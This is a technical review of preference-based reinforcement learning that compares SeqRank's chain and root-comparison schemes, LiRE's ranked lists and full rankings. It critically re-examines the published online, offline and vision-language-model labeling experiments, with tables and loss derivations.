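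Hwang and colleagues conclude from the standard deviations that root comparison is more stable than the chain in locomotion and the most stable of the three schemes in manipulation.

The raw standard deviations don't support the locomotion claim. Root comparison varied more than the chain in three of the five tasks (quadruped walk, humanoid walk and hopper hop). Its average standard deviation, 117, is the highest of the three schemes, compared with 104 for the chain and 96 for independent pairs. The claim has more support if we divide each standard deviation by the average score, because root comparison then varies less than the chain in every locomotion task except humanoid walk. This measure is reasonable when rewards differ by a factor of ten between tasks, but it also favors whichever scheme scores higher.

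In manipulation, root comparison has the lowest average standard deviation, at 25.9 points, compared with 32.6 for independent pairs and 35.1 for the chain. Most of its advantage over independent pairs comes from door open, where root comparison had no failed runs. Without that task, the averages are 30.0 for root comparison and 30.8 for independent pairs. In hammer, root comparison was the most variable of the three. Success rates near 100% also leave little room for variation, so a low standard deviation at those rates largely reflects the high average.

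### More answers on the quadruped

Hwang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of answers in quadruped walk, using 100, 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000. With more answers, the agents trained with chains and root series reached higher average rewards, and their results varied less. Root comparison outperformed the agents trained on the true reward when it had enough answers. Its average was still 115 points lower than theirs at 1,000 answers, so it must have overtaken them at 2,500 or 4,000.

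The test never varied the amount of preference data and the dependence among labels separately, so it can't show which affects performance more. Hwang and colleagues interpret it as evidence that, given enough answers, the amount of added data has the larger effect. But more answers mean more labels under any scheme, and usually more sessions, which improve even the pessimistic bounds for dependent data. Measuring the effect of dependence would require keeping the number of labels fixed and changing how many share a segment.

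They attribute the win over the true-reward agents to the learned reward being dense, meaning that it gives the policy useful guidance at most steps. That is plausible, since a learned reward can be easier to optimize than the one it imitates. But the true-reward agents' average of 843.3 has a standard error of 78, and at least one bad run pulled it down. A scheme could beat that average by avoiding such a run, without having a better reward. Either way, the true-reward agents' scores are not an upper bound, since other agents scored higher.

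For anyone paying for labels, a more useful test would measure how many answers each scheme needs to reach a given score. The two main tables compare scores at a fixed number of answers, and a 25% gain in success doesn't translate into needing 25% fewer answers. Where the score rises slowly with more answers, it could take thousands more to match even a small gain.

### Recorded examples and averages

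The recordings that Hwang and colleagues chose for their slides show larger differences between the schemes than the averages do. The quadruped earns 112.2 when trained with independent pairs, 457.7 with the chain and 934.0 with root comparison. Root comparison therefore leads independent pairs by 822 points, more than twice the average lead of 375. In walker walk, the recordings score 730.2, 820.9 and 985.1 in the same order, a lead of 255 points compared with an average of 45.

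In the hammer task, the example agents trained with the chain and with root comparison drive in the nail, while the one trained with independent pairs fails. Over ten runs, however, the chain and independent pairs had almost the same success rate (30.8% and 31.0%).

The recordings still help show what a difference in score means. On their project page, Hwang and colleagues point out that the quadruped trained with independent pairs never manages to turn its body over. In one drawer scenario, all three agents succeed, but the arm oscillates widely after training with independent pairs and slightly after training with the chain, a difference the success rate doesn't reflect. The slides also show that the agents succeeded at step 51 with independent pairs, 41 with the chain and 40 with root comparison.

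### Four differences at once

Switching from independent pairs to root comparison changes at least four things, so the cause of the gains in the tables would be uncertain even if every gain were certain.

The first is the number of labels. A session of 100 answers yields on average 43% more labels with a chain and 92% more with a root series.

More labels can also mean more training, since the number of reward-model updates depends on the number of labels in the analysis by Hwang and colleagues. If their experiments followed that rule with a batch size of 50, then 1,000 answers in ten sessions would give 20 updates for independent pairs, 28 for the chain and 38 for root comparison. Some of the gain could then come from longer training, which by itself helped independent pairs in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Making the same number of updates after each block of questions would easily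 remove this difference. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, for example, makes 50 updates after each block.

The third difference works against the new schemes, because they show the teacher about half as many distinct segments. If variety helps the reward model, the other differences must outweigh this loss.

Finally, root comparison changes which segments are compared. In a session of 100 answers, the best segment appears in an average of 51 questions under root comparison, at most two in a chain, and only one with independent pairs. Suppose a few clips in the buffer show a hopper leaving the ground and the rest show it lying on the floor. Most random pairs then compare two clips of it lying on the floor, which teaches the reward model little about hopping. A root series soon finds one of the better clips and compares the others with it.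 This might explain why the hopper and the quadruped gained so much, but the experiments don't show which clips the teacher saw.

*ResponseRank* aptly describes SeqRank as combining a querying strategy with data augmentation. The querying strategy determines the third and fourth differences, and the augmentation produces the first and perhaps the second. Hwang and colleagues credit the gains mainly to feedback efficiency, which comes from the augmentation, but their tables don't isolate its effect.

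### A clue from the chain

A chain and a root series use the same number of segments, so a difference in variety can't explain why root comparison did better than chain comparison.

In the manipulation tasks, going from independent pairs to the chain added 43% more labels and halved the number of segments, and average success rose by 0.8 points. Going from the chain to root comparison added 34% more labels with the same number of segments, and success rose by 15.6 points. If the extra labels explained all of the second increase, the larger proportional increase in labels in the first step should have added about 19 points. Halving the number of segments must then have lowered success by about 18 points to leave a net gain of only 0.8.

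A disadvantage that large seems unlikely. Choi and colleagues' ranked lists contained about a quarter as many segments as independent pairs did and still led to better average results, although those tests used stored data and a different learner. More likely, part of root comparison's advantage comes from repeatedly comparing new behavior with good behavior. The same reasoning applies to extra training steps if their number rises in proportion to the number of labels.

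This result is only suggestive, because the standard error on the chain's gain is 6.7 points and the calculation assumes that labels and variety have separate, additive effects. In locomotion, where the chain did better, the calculation would need a smaller penalty for lost variety.

Training on the same root series with and without the inferred labels would isolate their effect. A second test could train agents on independent pairs with as many reward-model updates as root comparison uses. If those agents performed as well as agents trained with root comparison, the extra updates would be enough to explain its advantage.

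### The teacher and the baseline

The teacher in these simulations never errs, and it prefers the segment with the higher reward however small the difference, so it can rank two clips that would look identical to a person. Each of these fine distinctions also helps determine the next defender in a root series, and the inferred labels spread it to other pairs. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* uses a teacher that also never errs but calls two segments equal when their rewards are close enough. Root comparison with such a teacher would need a rule for ties, such as keeping the current defender. Early in training, when most clips are equally bad, it would also receive fewer strict preferences from which to infer others.

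The choice of baseline also matters. Hwang and colleagues describe the conventional approach as sampling each segment at random, whereas the program in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* uses the disagreement-based selection of Christiano and colleagues. If independent pairs in the SeqRank experiments were random, then root comparison has not yet been tested against a baseline whose pairs are also carefully chosen. Disagreement-based selection does not always beat random selection, so it's hard to predict how root comparison would perform against it.

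### Later simulations

These results date from 2023. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of root comparison on these tasks or on any others where the agent collects new experience as it trains. Hwang and colleagues provided their source code with the paper, so a rerun should be feasible.

*SENIOR* (2025) tests a method of selecting questions and guiding exploration under conditions close to those needed for a comparison with SeqRank. It uses a simulated teacher, six Meta-World tasks, including door open and window open, and both of SeqRank's learners, PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net. But its five baselines are those two learners and three other methods, and SeqRank is not among them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tries to get more from each judgment by having a simulated teacher rate single behaviors on a scale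 instead of comparing two, so its experiments don't show how root comparison would perform against ratings.

Better learners may also change how much the arrangement of comparisons matters. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), an online method scores 597.2 on quadruped walk, compared with 279.7 for PrefPPO, an older preference-based method. That gain of about 318 points is nearly as large as the 375-point gain from root comparison. The absolute scores can't be compared with SeqRank's, because the learners and training conditions differ. It's unknown whether the two gains would add up. A stronger learner might need fewer labels and so benefit less from inferred ones, or it might make better use of the inferred labels.

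One later study has tested the chain. Choi and colleagues compared it with independent pairs and ranked lists on stored data, but did not include root comparison.

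## Tests on stored robot data

Choi and colleagues tested the chain in *offline* learning, where an agent trains only on a fixed archive of recorded behavior. All of the comparison schemes can still be used, because people can compare segments from the archive. The schemes are also easier to compare offline, because they all draw at random from the same segments. In the online experiments, each session's answers changed the policy, which changed the segments available for the next session. The program trains a reward model once, scores every stored step with it, and then trains a policy on those scores.

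### When wrong rewards work

The policy's success rate tests the reward model only if success depends on the reward, and on many older datasets it hardly does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents, many on data whose true rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On recordings of a simulated hopper from D4RL, a popular offline benchmark, agents trained on wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that had collected the data and a policy trained to imitate the data. Some also outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

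Li and colleagues trace this to the pessimism of offline learners combined with a bias in the data. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so the usual algorithms penalize actions that lead to situations outside the archive. A hopper recording ends when the hopper falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. An agent that stays within the archive for as long as possible therefore stays upright, whatever the reward. The effect mostly disappeared for a simulated cheetah, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps. It was also weaker in archives with more varied behavior, where an agent can stay within the data in many ways and some of those ways are bad.

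Two comparison schemes could produce equally good policies on this kind of data even if the reward model learned nothing from one of them. Switching to Meta-World tasks isn't enough to prevent this, because Li and colleagues found similar robustness on those tasks in data from scripted controllers.

Choi and colleagues therefore collected new archives. For each of eight Meta-World tasks, they trained three agents online with the true reward and saved all their experience from the start of training. They stopped training when the average success rate was near 50% (the actual rates ranged from 32% to 78%). They then trained offline agents on each archive with different rewards. Averaged over the eight tasks, success was 86.1% with the true reward, 10.3% with all rewards set to zero, 9.4% with random rewards and 0.3% with the true reward negated.

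Kang and Oh (2025) reused these datasets in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and say that agents cannot learn from them with incorrect rewards. That is nearly true, but an agent trained with all rewards set to zero still succeeded about a quarter of the time on two tasks, drawer open and sweep into.

### SeqRank against ranked lists

Choi and colleagues compared independent pairs, SeqRank and LiRE's ranked lists using the same number of answers, simulated teacher and policy learner, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Each segment lasted 25 steps. The table shows averages over six runs with 500 answers. Results are success rates in percent for the manipulation tasks and total reward per episode for the last three rows. All three schemes use a *linear score function*, a change to the loss explained below.

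| Task | Zero reward | Independent pairs | SeqRank | Ranked lists | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press behind a wall | 1.7 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| Lever pull | 1.3 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Dial turn | 16.1 | 77.3 | 59.8 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| Sweep | 0.2 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into | 24.7 | 49.7 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 78.8 |
| Drawer open | 25.7 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
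| Mean of all eight manipulation tasks | 10.3 | 53.7 | 61.8 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Hopper hop | 18.9 | 54.0 | 80.8 | 99.1 | 158.0 |
| Walker walk | 189.6 | 677.4 | 698.8 | 822.3 | 839.6 |
| Humanoid walk | 60.4 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 104.1 | 250.9 |

With 1,000 answers, mean success in manipulation rose to 67.5% for SeqRank and 82.9% for ranked lists.

With 500 answers, ranked lists led SeqRank by 13.0 points, which is about 3.9 times the standard error of the difference if the published spreads are standard deviations over six runs. More than half of that lead comes from one task, the button behind a wall, and without it the lead is 7.0 points. SeqRank matched ranked lists in drawer open and sweep into, and did better in sweep, where it led by 18 points with 1,000 answers (94.3% to 75.9%).

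SeqRank beat independent pairs by 8.2 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. This is better evidence for the chain than the online manipulation tests, where it gained only 0.8 points. However, the gain was uneven across tasks. SeqRank did 17 points worse than independent pairs in dial turn, and neither scheme did much better than zero reward in humanoid walk.

### Which SeqRank this was

Choi and colleagues appear to have tested SeqRank here with the chain rather than root comparison, the stronger variant in the online simulations. They describe SeqRank as sequential pairwise comparison, quote the chain's theoretical efficiency of 1.392, and never mention root comparison. The length of their lists also roughly matches the chain. An unbroken rising or falling stretch in a long chain without ties contains 2.5 segments on average, and SeqRank's lists averaged 2.3 levels of preference.

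SeqRank's yield of 2.2 labels per answer isn't enough to tell which variant was used, because root comparison averages about 2 without ties and a chain can reach 2.2 with ties. For example, a long chain would yield 2.25 labels per answer if the segments fell at random into three equally common levels.

The schemes turn the same 500 answers into very different training sets:

| Scheme | Labels | Distinct segments | Levels per list |
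|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 500 | 1,000 | – |
| SeqRank | about 1,100 | 501 | 2.3 |
| Ranked lists | about 5,700 | about 237 | 9.3 |

The ties also introduce errors, even though the teacher applies its rule perfectly. The teacher treats differences in total reward below 12.5 as ties. If three segments have total rewards of 100, 110 and 120, it calls the first two equal and the last two equal, but it would prefer the third to the first. SeqRank and LiRE both assume that equality is transitive, so they would infer that the first and third are equal. Some inferred labels in these tests must therefore differ from the answers the teacher would have given.

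### Changing the loss

Choi and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model with a general score function $\phi$, applied to each segment's total reward:

$$P_\theta[\sigma_i \succ \sigma_j] = \frac{\phi(\hat r_\theta(\sigma_i))}{\phi(\hat r_\theta(\sigma_i)) + \phi(\hat r_\theta(\sigma_j))}.$$

LiRE uses $\phi(x) = x$ instead of the usual $\phi(x) = \exp(x)$, and restricts the reward of each step to between 0 and 2 to keep the probability positive. For the two segments in the earlier example, with totals of 2.0 and 1.0, the linear score predicts 0.667 instead of 0.731. The prediction now depends on the ratio of the two totals, not their difference. Doubling both totals leaves the prediction unchanged, but adding 10 to both lowers it to 12/23, or 0.522.

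The choice of score affects how the model spreads out its rewards. With the exponential score and step rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two 25-step segments can differ by up to 50. A gap of 5 gives a predicted probability of 99.3%, so the model can fit nearly every answer using a small part of its range. With the linear score, that probability requires one total to be 148 times the other. Fitting a ranked list of nine levels well requires each level's total to be several times that of the level below, which puts the widest gaps at the top. Choi and colleagues found wider gaps among the high-reward segments in the box-close task. This probably helps a policy, because it has to distinguish good behavior from nearly good behavior.

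Changing the loss had as large an effect as changing the scheme. The table gives mean success over the eight tasks with 500 answers.

| Scheme | Exponential score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4% | 53.7% |
| SeqRank | 50.3% | 61.8% |
| Ranked lists | 45.9% | 74.8% |

Replacing independent pairs with ranked lists adds 5 points with the exponential score and 21 with the linear score, so most of LiRE's advantage requires both ranked lists and the linear score. With the exponential score, SeqRank outperforms ranked lists on average, but only because of lever pull, where SeqRank scored 95.7% and ranked lists 57.9%. On the other seven tasks, both average about 44%.

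The SeqRank figures in the exponential column come from the main results of Choi and colleagues, which don't specify SeqRank's score function. Their appendix suggests it was exponential, because SeqRank scores 97.1% on lever pull there with the exponential score and 74.3% with the linear one. If so, the main results compare SeqRank using the weaker loss with LiRE using the stronger one, and LiRE's apparent lead of 24.5 points is almost twice the 13.0 points attributable to the lists.

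Lever pull is an unreliable task for judging these methods. OPRL, which collects preferences on pairs where several reward models disagree, scores 54.7% on it in the main results and 96.0% in the appendix, apparently with the same score function and number of answers.

Under the exponential score, some of the reward models were barely better than a reward of zero everywhere. In the sweep into task, independent pairs led to 24.8% success and SeqRank to 25.7%, compared with 24.7% for zero reward. Both were also close to the zero-reward level in the task with a button behind a wall. Without the check on wrong rewards, a reader might think a 25% success rate showed that the reward model had learned something.

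Some of the linear score's advantage may come from faster learning. When Choi and colleagues trained for 5,000 epochs instead of 300, the linear score's lead with ranked lists shrank from 29 points to about 6. Two tasks in that comparison have identical results, 77.27 ± 13.52, so one of them may be a copying error. The choice of loss also matters. With the same lists, fitting whole rankings instead of pairs raised success on the sweep task from 77.5% to 99.5% but lowered it on the task with a button behind a wall from 79.1% to 17.7%.

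The linear score also improved PEBBLE in Choi and colleagues' online tests. Nobody appears to have tried the linear score with root comparison, so the gains Hwang and colleagues reported could grow or shrink under a different loss.

### Longer lists with the same number of answers

Choi and colleagues varied *Q*, the limit on answers per list, which LiRE usually sets to 100. They kept the total at 500 answers and the score function linear. A limit of 1 is equivalent to using independent pairs, and a limit of 500 puts everything in one list. The table gives success rates in percent.

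| Answers per list | Button press from above | Lever pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9 | 70.2 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 69.8 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 70.5 |
| 20 | 65.1 | 92.7 |
| 50 | 71.3 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 67.2 | 95.7 |
| 500 | 77.7 | 99.3 |
| SeqRank | 54.9 | 74.3 |

Longer lists mostly did better even though they contain fewer distinct segments, so in these two tasks whatever they added outweighed the loss of variety. SeqRank did about as well as lists of two answers, which is consistent with its short stretches.

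Choi and colleagues attribute the gains to the information about preference strength in long lists, but the extra labels also mean more training updates. With a batch size of 512, 500 independent labels fit into one batch, so 300 epochs give 300 updates. If every epoch covers all the labels, SeqRank's 1,100 labels give 900 updates, and the 5,700 labels from ranked lists give 3,600. The tests with 5,000 epochs suggest that the extra updates are only part of the explanation, but they cover neither SeqRank nor independent pairs with the linear score.

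Ranked lists needed far fewer answers than independent pairs or SeqRank. With the same linear score, ranked lists averaged 66.1% success with 200 answers, while with 500 answers independent pairs averaged 53.7% and SeqRank 61.8%.

Choi and colleagues also combined ranked lists with OPRL's method of selecting questions by disagreement. This improved results on the sweep into and lever pull tasks but worsened them on button press. They suspect that selecting by disagreement can lead to too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart.

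### Coarse and mistaken answers

The teacher's threshold for calling two segments equal had a large effect on LiRE, which performed better when a lower threshold allowed finer distinctions. When Choi and colleagues doubled the threshold to 25, LiRE's advantage over independent pairs in the button-press task largely disappeared.

The number of labels per answer is therefore a poor measure of a scheme, because a teacher that makes coarser distinctions raises it while the policy gets worse. Many of the additional labels only mark two segments as about equally good. This also suggests that LiRE would help less with people who can't see small differences between segments, or with tasks where those differences are subtle.

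To imitate mistakes, Choi and colleagues reversed strict preferences with a probability of up to 30%, and turned ties into strict preferences at the same rate. This noise reduced performance less with ranked lists than with independent pairs. In lever pull, ranked lists with 30% noise still did better than independent pairs without any, even though a single wrong answer can send a segment to the wrong half of the list. At 30% noise, a segment that needs two answers has only a 49% chance of getting both right. But a misplaced segment still appears in labels with many others, and its labels with segments far above or below both its true and its assigned position remain correct.

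The noise test omits SeqRank, so it does not check the calculation that one wrong answer produces about two false labels in a chain. Random reversals also differ from most human mistakes because they affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

### Every pair, or one comparison per two segments

Another experiment comes closer to varying only the number of labels. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced CPL, a method that trains a policy directly on preferences without a reward model. They built two kinds of training set from stored Meta-World behavior. A *dense* set has a label for every possible pair of segments, which amounts to a complete ranked list. A *sparse* set has one comparison for every two segments, like independent pairs. A program labeled the pairs based on how far each segment's actions fell short of a fully trained agent's.

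The main comparison is between 2,500 segments with dense labels and 20,000 segments with sparse labels. CPL did better with the dense set, although that set covers fewer situations. But the dense set would need more answers from people. The sparse set needs 10,000. The dense set has about 3.1 million pairs, and ranking its 2,500 segments would take about 24,600 answers even with efficient sorting and no ties.

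Hejna and colleagues also kept 5,000 segments fixed and increased the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved on every task except plate slide. Their baseline with a reward model, which is closer to SeqRank and LiRE, benefited less and sometimes got worse. They suspect that its reward model didn't fit the larger sets of comparisons well enough. They had also tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and didn't retune for other amounts.

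These results suggest that extra labels on the same segments don't always help a reward model, which is consistent with the small gain from ranked lists under the exponential score and short training. The best arrangement may also depend on the learner. Hejna and colleagues attribute CPL's gains to its contrastive loss, which raises the probability of preferred actions relative to rejected ones and so benefits from more informative pairs.

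### Other learners on similar data

Two later studies suggest caution about small differences between schemes. In one, Kang and Oh reran the independent-pairs baseline of Choi and colleagues on the eight manipulation tasks with 500 answers. They took their scores for the other existing methods from the LiRE paper but measured this one themselves, apparently with the exponential score. The baseline averaged 49.2%, compared with 40.4% in the original study. Box close rose from 10.3% to 29.1% and lever pull from 50.5% to 79.3%. Rerunning the same scheme therefore raised the average about as much as switching from independent pairs to SeqRank.

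Kang and Oh then replaced the policy learner with APPO, which trains the policy against a second model. That model searches for rewards that stay close to the learned reward but under which the policy would do badly. With the same kind of reward model and the same randomly chosen pairs, success rose from 0.3% to 64.3% on the task with a button behind a wall, but fell from 87.0% to 26.8% on the sweep task. The near-total failure of independent pairs on the button task therefore does not show that their labels contained too little information. The success rate depends on both the reward model and the policy learner, and the task that contributes most to LiRE's lead over SeqRank is one where the choice of learner has a very large effect.

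Other offline work has focused on which pairs to ask about or how to use them. CLARIFY, a 2025 method described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, builds preferences into its representation of each trajectory to select more informative questions.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) took the opposite approach to LiRE and discarded the pairings. Its method, SARA, puts preferred segments in one set, rejected segments in another, and segments from tied pairs in both. It then learns a summary of each set and rewards behavior that resembles the summary of the preferred set. SARA is meant to tolerate labeling errors. Its results stayed stable with error rates of up to 20%, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on individual datasets.

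Inferred labels would not help a method like this. The winner in an inferred label has already won a direct comparison and the loser has lost one, so both segments are already in the right sets. Linked comparisons would also make the sets less distinct. With independent pairs and no ties, each segment belongs to exactly one set, but in a long chain about a third of the segments beat one neighbor and lose to the other, so they belong to both. In a root series of 101 segments, only about five ever win, which leaves very few examples of preferred behavior to learn from.

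## Ranking several behaviors in one question

The schemes so far all build their labels from two-way answers. A program can instead show a person several segments at once and ask for the whole order, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. One ranking of *K* segments labels all *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of five yields 10 labels, compared with an average of just under 2 per answer in a long root series. That ranking also covers five distinct segments, compared with two for an independent pair. But each ranking takes more work than a two-way answer, so labels per answer is no longer a fair measure of effort.

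### Two ways to fit a ranking

The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all *K* segments, then the best of those left, and so on. For the ranking $\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K$, the predicted probability is

$$P_\theta[\sigma_1 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K] = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp \hat r_\theta(\sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r_\theta(\sigma_j)},$$

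and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With *K* = 2 it is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The alternative is rank-breaking, which here means adding up the Bradley-Terry losses of all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives segments X, Y and Z total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the person ranks them in that order.

| | Whole ranking | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | X best of three: 0.665; Y over Z: 0.731 | X over Y: 0.731; Y over Z: 0.731; X over Z: 0.881 |
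| Product | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| Loss | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| Loss if the person reverses the order | 3.72 | 4.75 |

The two products differ because rank-breaking treats the three preferences as independent. It therefore assigns about 13% of the probability to circular results, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which no ranking can contain. The probability it uses for each pair is still correct, because under the Plackett-Luce model, the chance that X ranks above Y in a complete ranking is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair.

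Robotics researchers use both losses. *HALO* (2025) fits the Plackett-Luce loss to ranked actions to learn a reward for robot navigation, while *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) splits users' rankings of robot behaviors into pairs.

### How many pairs a ranking is worth

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyze both losses for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that both estimates converge to the true weights, and that with enough data the whole-ranking estimate has the smaller variance. In their simulation, with three features and up to 500 rankings of four or nine options, the whole-ranking loss also had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine options.

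The size of that lead is easy to calculate when the options are drawn at random and are about equally good, and the person's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. For this case, the table gives the number of independent pairwise answers that would determine the weights as well as one ranking does.

| Options ranked | Labels | Worth in pairs, whole ranking | Worth in pairs, split |
|---|---|---|---|
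| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking of five behaviors into pairs loses only about 8% of its information, but the number of labels greatly overstates how much information they carry. The 36 labels from a ranking of nine carry about as much as the answers to 11 or 12 separate questions.

The error bounds that Zhu and colleagues prove don't show this benefit. For the whole-ranking loss, the bound gets worse as *K* grows, which they attribute to a loose analysis. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, were the first to prove a guarantee that improves with *K*. In their setting, the program chooses up to *K* options in each of *T* rounds, receives a ranking, and finally outputs a policy. They measure how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best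 possible. With *d* features and *K* options in every round, the main term of their upper bound is of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

ignoring logarithms. Doubling the number of options therefore helps as much as doubling the number of rounds. They also prove that no method can do better than order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case, which leaves a gap of $\sqrt{K}$ between the two bounds.

Their upper bound has the same main term for both losses, but a smaller remainder for rank-breaking. In simulations with five features and 100 options, the shortfall decreased as *K* rose from 2 to 10. After 200 rounds with *K* = 5, it was about 0.04 with the whole-ranking loss and 0.02 with rank-breaking.

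This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compare the best possible fit under each loss, whereas Lee and colleagues update their estimate once per round and never return to old data. Their whole-ranking version also estimates how informative each set of options would be from a few random samples, while the rank-breaking version calculates this exactly. They attribute rank-breaking's better results to that difference. Rank-breaking also makes 10 small updates for each ranking of five, compared with five for the whole-ranking version, which may have helped. It was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds with *K* = 10, compared with 6.9 seconds.

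### The cost to the person

Both analyses count rankings without accounting for how long each one takes. If a person's time per ranking grew in proportion to *K*, then *T* would shrink by the same factor and the gain in the upper bound would vanish. By the table above, a ranking of five beats independent pairs if it takes less than 5.4 times as long as one pair, or about 22 seconds at 4 seconds per pair. Sorting five segments pair by pair can take seven comparisons, or 28 seconds at the same pace, but someone who has just watched all five clips can probably judge faster than that, so the two schemes are close.

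Longer rankings may also be less accurate. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to small *K* because people can hold only a limited amount in mind, and they cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options.

Picking a favorite from several options is easier than ranking them all. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compares the two methods on simulated driving and lunar landing, with 25 questions. Full rankings were significantly better with either three or five options, and ranking three options worked as well as picking a favorite from five.

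Behaviors are harder to rank when they are similar. To avoid this, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, sample many candidate behaviors, group them into clusters and show the person the center of each cluster. They tested this method with 100 simulated users who each ranked four behaviors 30 times. It recovered the users' preferences more accurately than a method that chose the most informative questions when there were 32 features, but less accurately when there were four or eight.

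### A vision-language model as the labeler

Vision-language models don't tire, so long rankings should suit them better than they suit people. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) tested this in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They trained a simulated robot arm on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button.

The model judged single images instead of recorded segments. Each run had 200 iterations of 500 steps, and the first 18 iterations were unsupervised exploration. In each of the other 182, the model received four questions about images drawn at random from the replay buffer. Each question contained three, four or five images for the ranking methods and two for the pairwise methods. In one pairwise baseline, the model chose the better image directly. In the other, an existing method called RL-VLM-F, it first described the two images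 and then chose between them in a second call.

The table gives the average success rate over five seeds, in percent, with the standard error. Each agent had 20 test episodes at the end of training.

| Method | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking, 3 images | 74 ± 10.7 | 40 ± 16.4 | 22 ± 5.6 |
| Whole ranking, 4 images | 86 ± 3.7 | 48 ± 19.3 | 41 ± 18.4 |
| Whole ranking, 5 images | 81 ± 10.2 | 54 ± 13.2 | 26 ± 6.2 |
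| Split ranking, 3 images | 83 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 18.7 | 36 ± 13.2 |
| Split ranking, 4 images | 84 ± 9.1 | 52 ± 16.0 | 45 ± 8.2 |
| Split ranking, 5 images | 89 ± 7.1 | 47 ± 22.0 | 7 ± 4.4 |
| Pairs, one call | 89 ± 5.1 | 39 ± 20.5 | 38 ± 15.9 |
| Pairs, two calls (RL-VLM-F) | 92 ± 4.9 | 39 ± 16.2 | 28 ± 12.3 |
| True reward | 86 ± 10.4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 88 ± 8.0 |

Pairwise labeling did best on the drawer, whole rankings of five on the door, and split rankings of four on the button. These leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the door, for example, whole rankings of five beat one-call pairs by 15 points, with a standard error of 22.

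Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses in nine matched tests, one for each combination of task and ranking size. Only the button task with five images gave a *p*-value below 0.05 (26% with whole rankings against 7% with split ones, *p* = 0.045), and correcting for nine tests raises it to 0.405. They still treat this result as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help. The 7% might reflect overfitting to correlated pairs, as in InstructGPT, but split rankings of five reached 89% on the drawer task, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

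Katkuri and colleagues also emphasize that in every task at least one ranking size was competitive with or better than the other methods. That standard favors rankings, because they get three attempts per loss while each pairwise method gets one. Average success across all three tasks and all ranking sizes was 52% for whole rankings, 54% for split rankings, 55% for one-call pairs and 53% for RL-VLM-F.

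Rankings and pairs nearly tied, which is surprising because rankings supplied much more data. Over a full run, 728 questions yield at most 728 labels from pairs and 7,280 from rankings of five, which use two and a half times as many images. With five seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the drawer task, there was little room for one because pairs already did as well as the true reward.

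### One question per iteration

In a second test, on the drawer task only, Katkuri and colleagues reduced the four questions per iteration to one, with three images. Success fell to 49% for whole rankings, with the five seeds ranging from 0% to 85%, and to 55% for split rankings, with seeds ranging from 0% to 100%. A run took 182 model calls. With four questions per iteration, one-call pairs had reached 89% using 728 calls, and RL-VLM-F had reached 92% using 1,456.

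Katkuri and colleagues note that the differences from the pairwise methods aren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.093 and 0.116), and that the whole-ranking agents matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five seeds. But with only five seeds, a 40-point gap that misses significance isn't evidence of equal performance. The test also had no pairwise run with 182 calls, so it can't show whether ranking several behaviors is a better use of a call than comparing two.

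The choice of images mattered much more. With one question per iteration, Katkuri and colleagues tried picking three images from different stages of the task instead of at random. Across three seeds, average success rose from 27% to 93%, about what the pairwise methods reached with at least four times as many calls. The researchers didn't try choosing images this way for the pairwise methods.

### How this bears on chains and root series

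Katkuri and colleagues didn't test either scheme, and their results don't transfer easily, because four questions mean very different things under different schemes.

| Four questions | Distinct segments or images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 8 | 4 |
| Chain, average | 5 | 5.2 |
| Root series, average | 5 | 5.4 |
| Rankings of three | 12 | 12 |
| Rankings of five | 20 | 40 |

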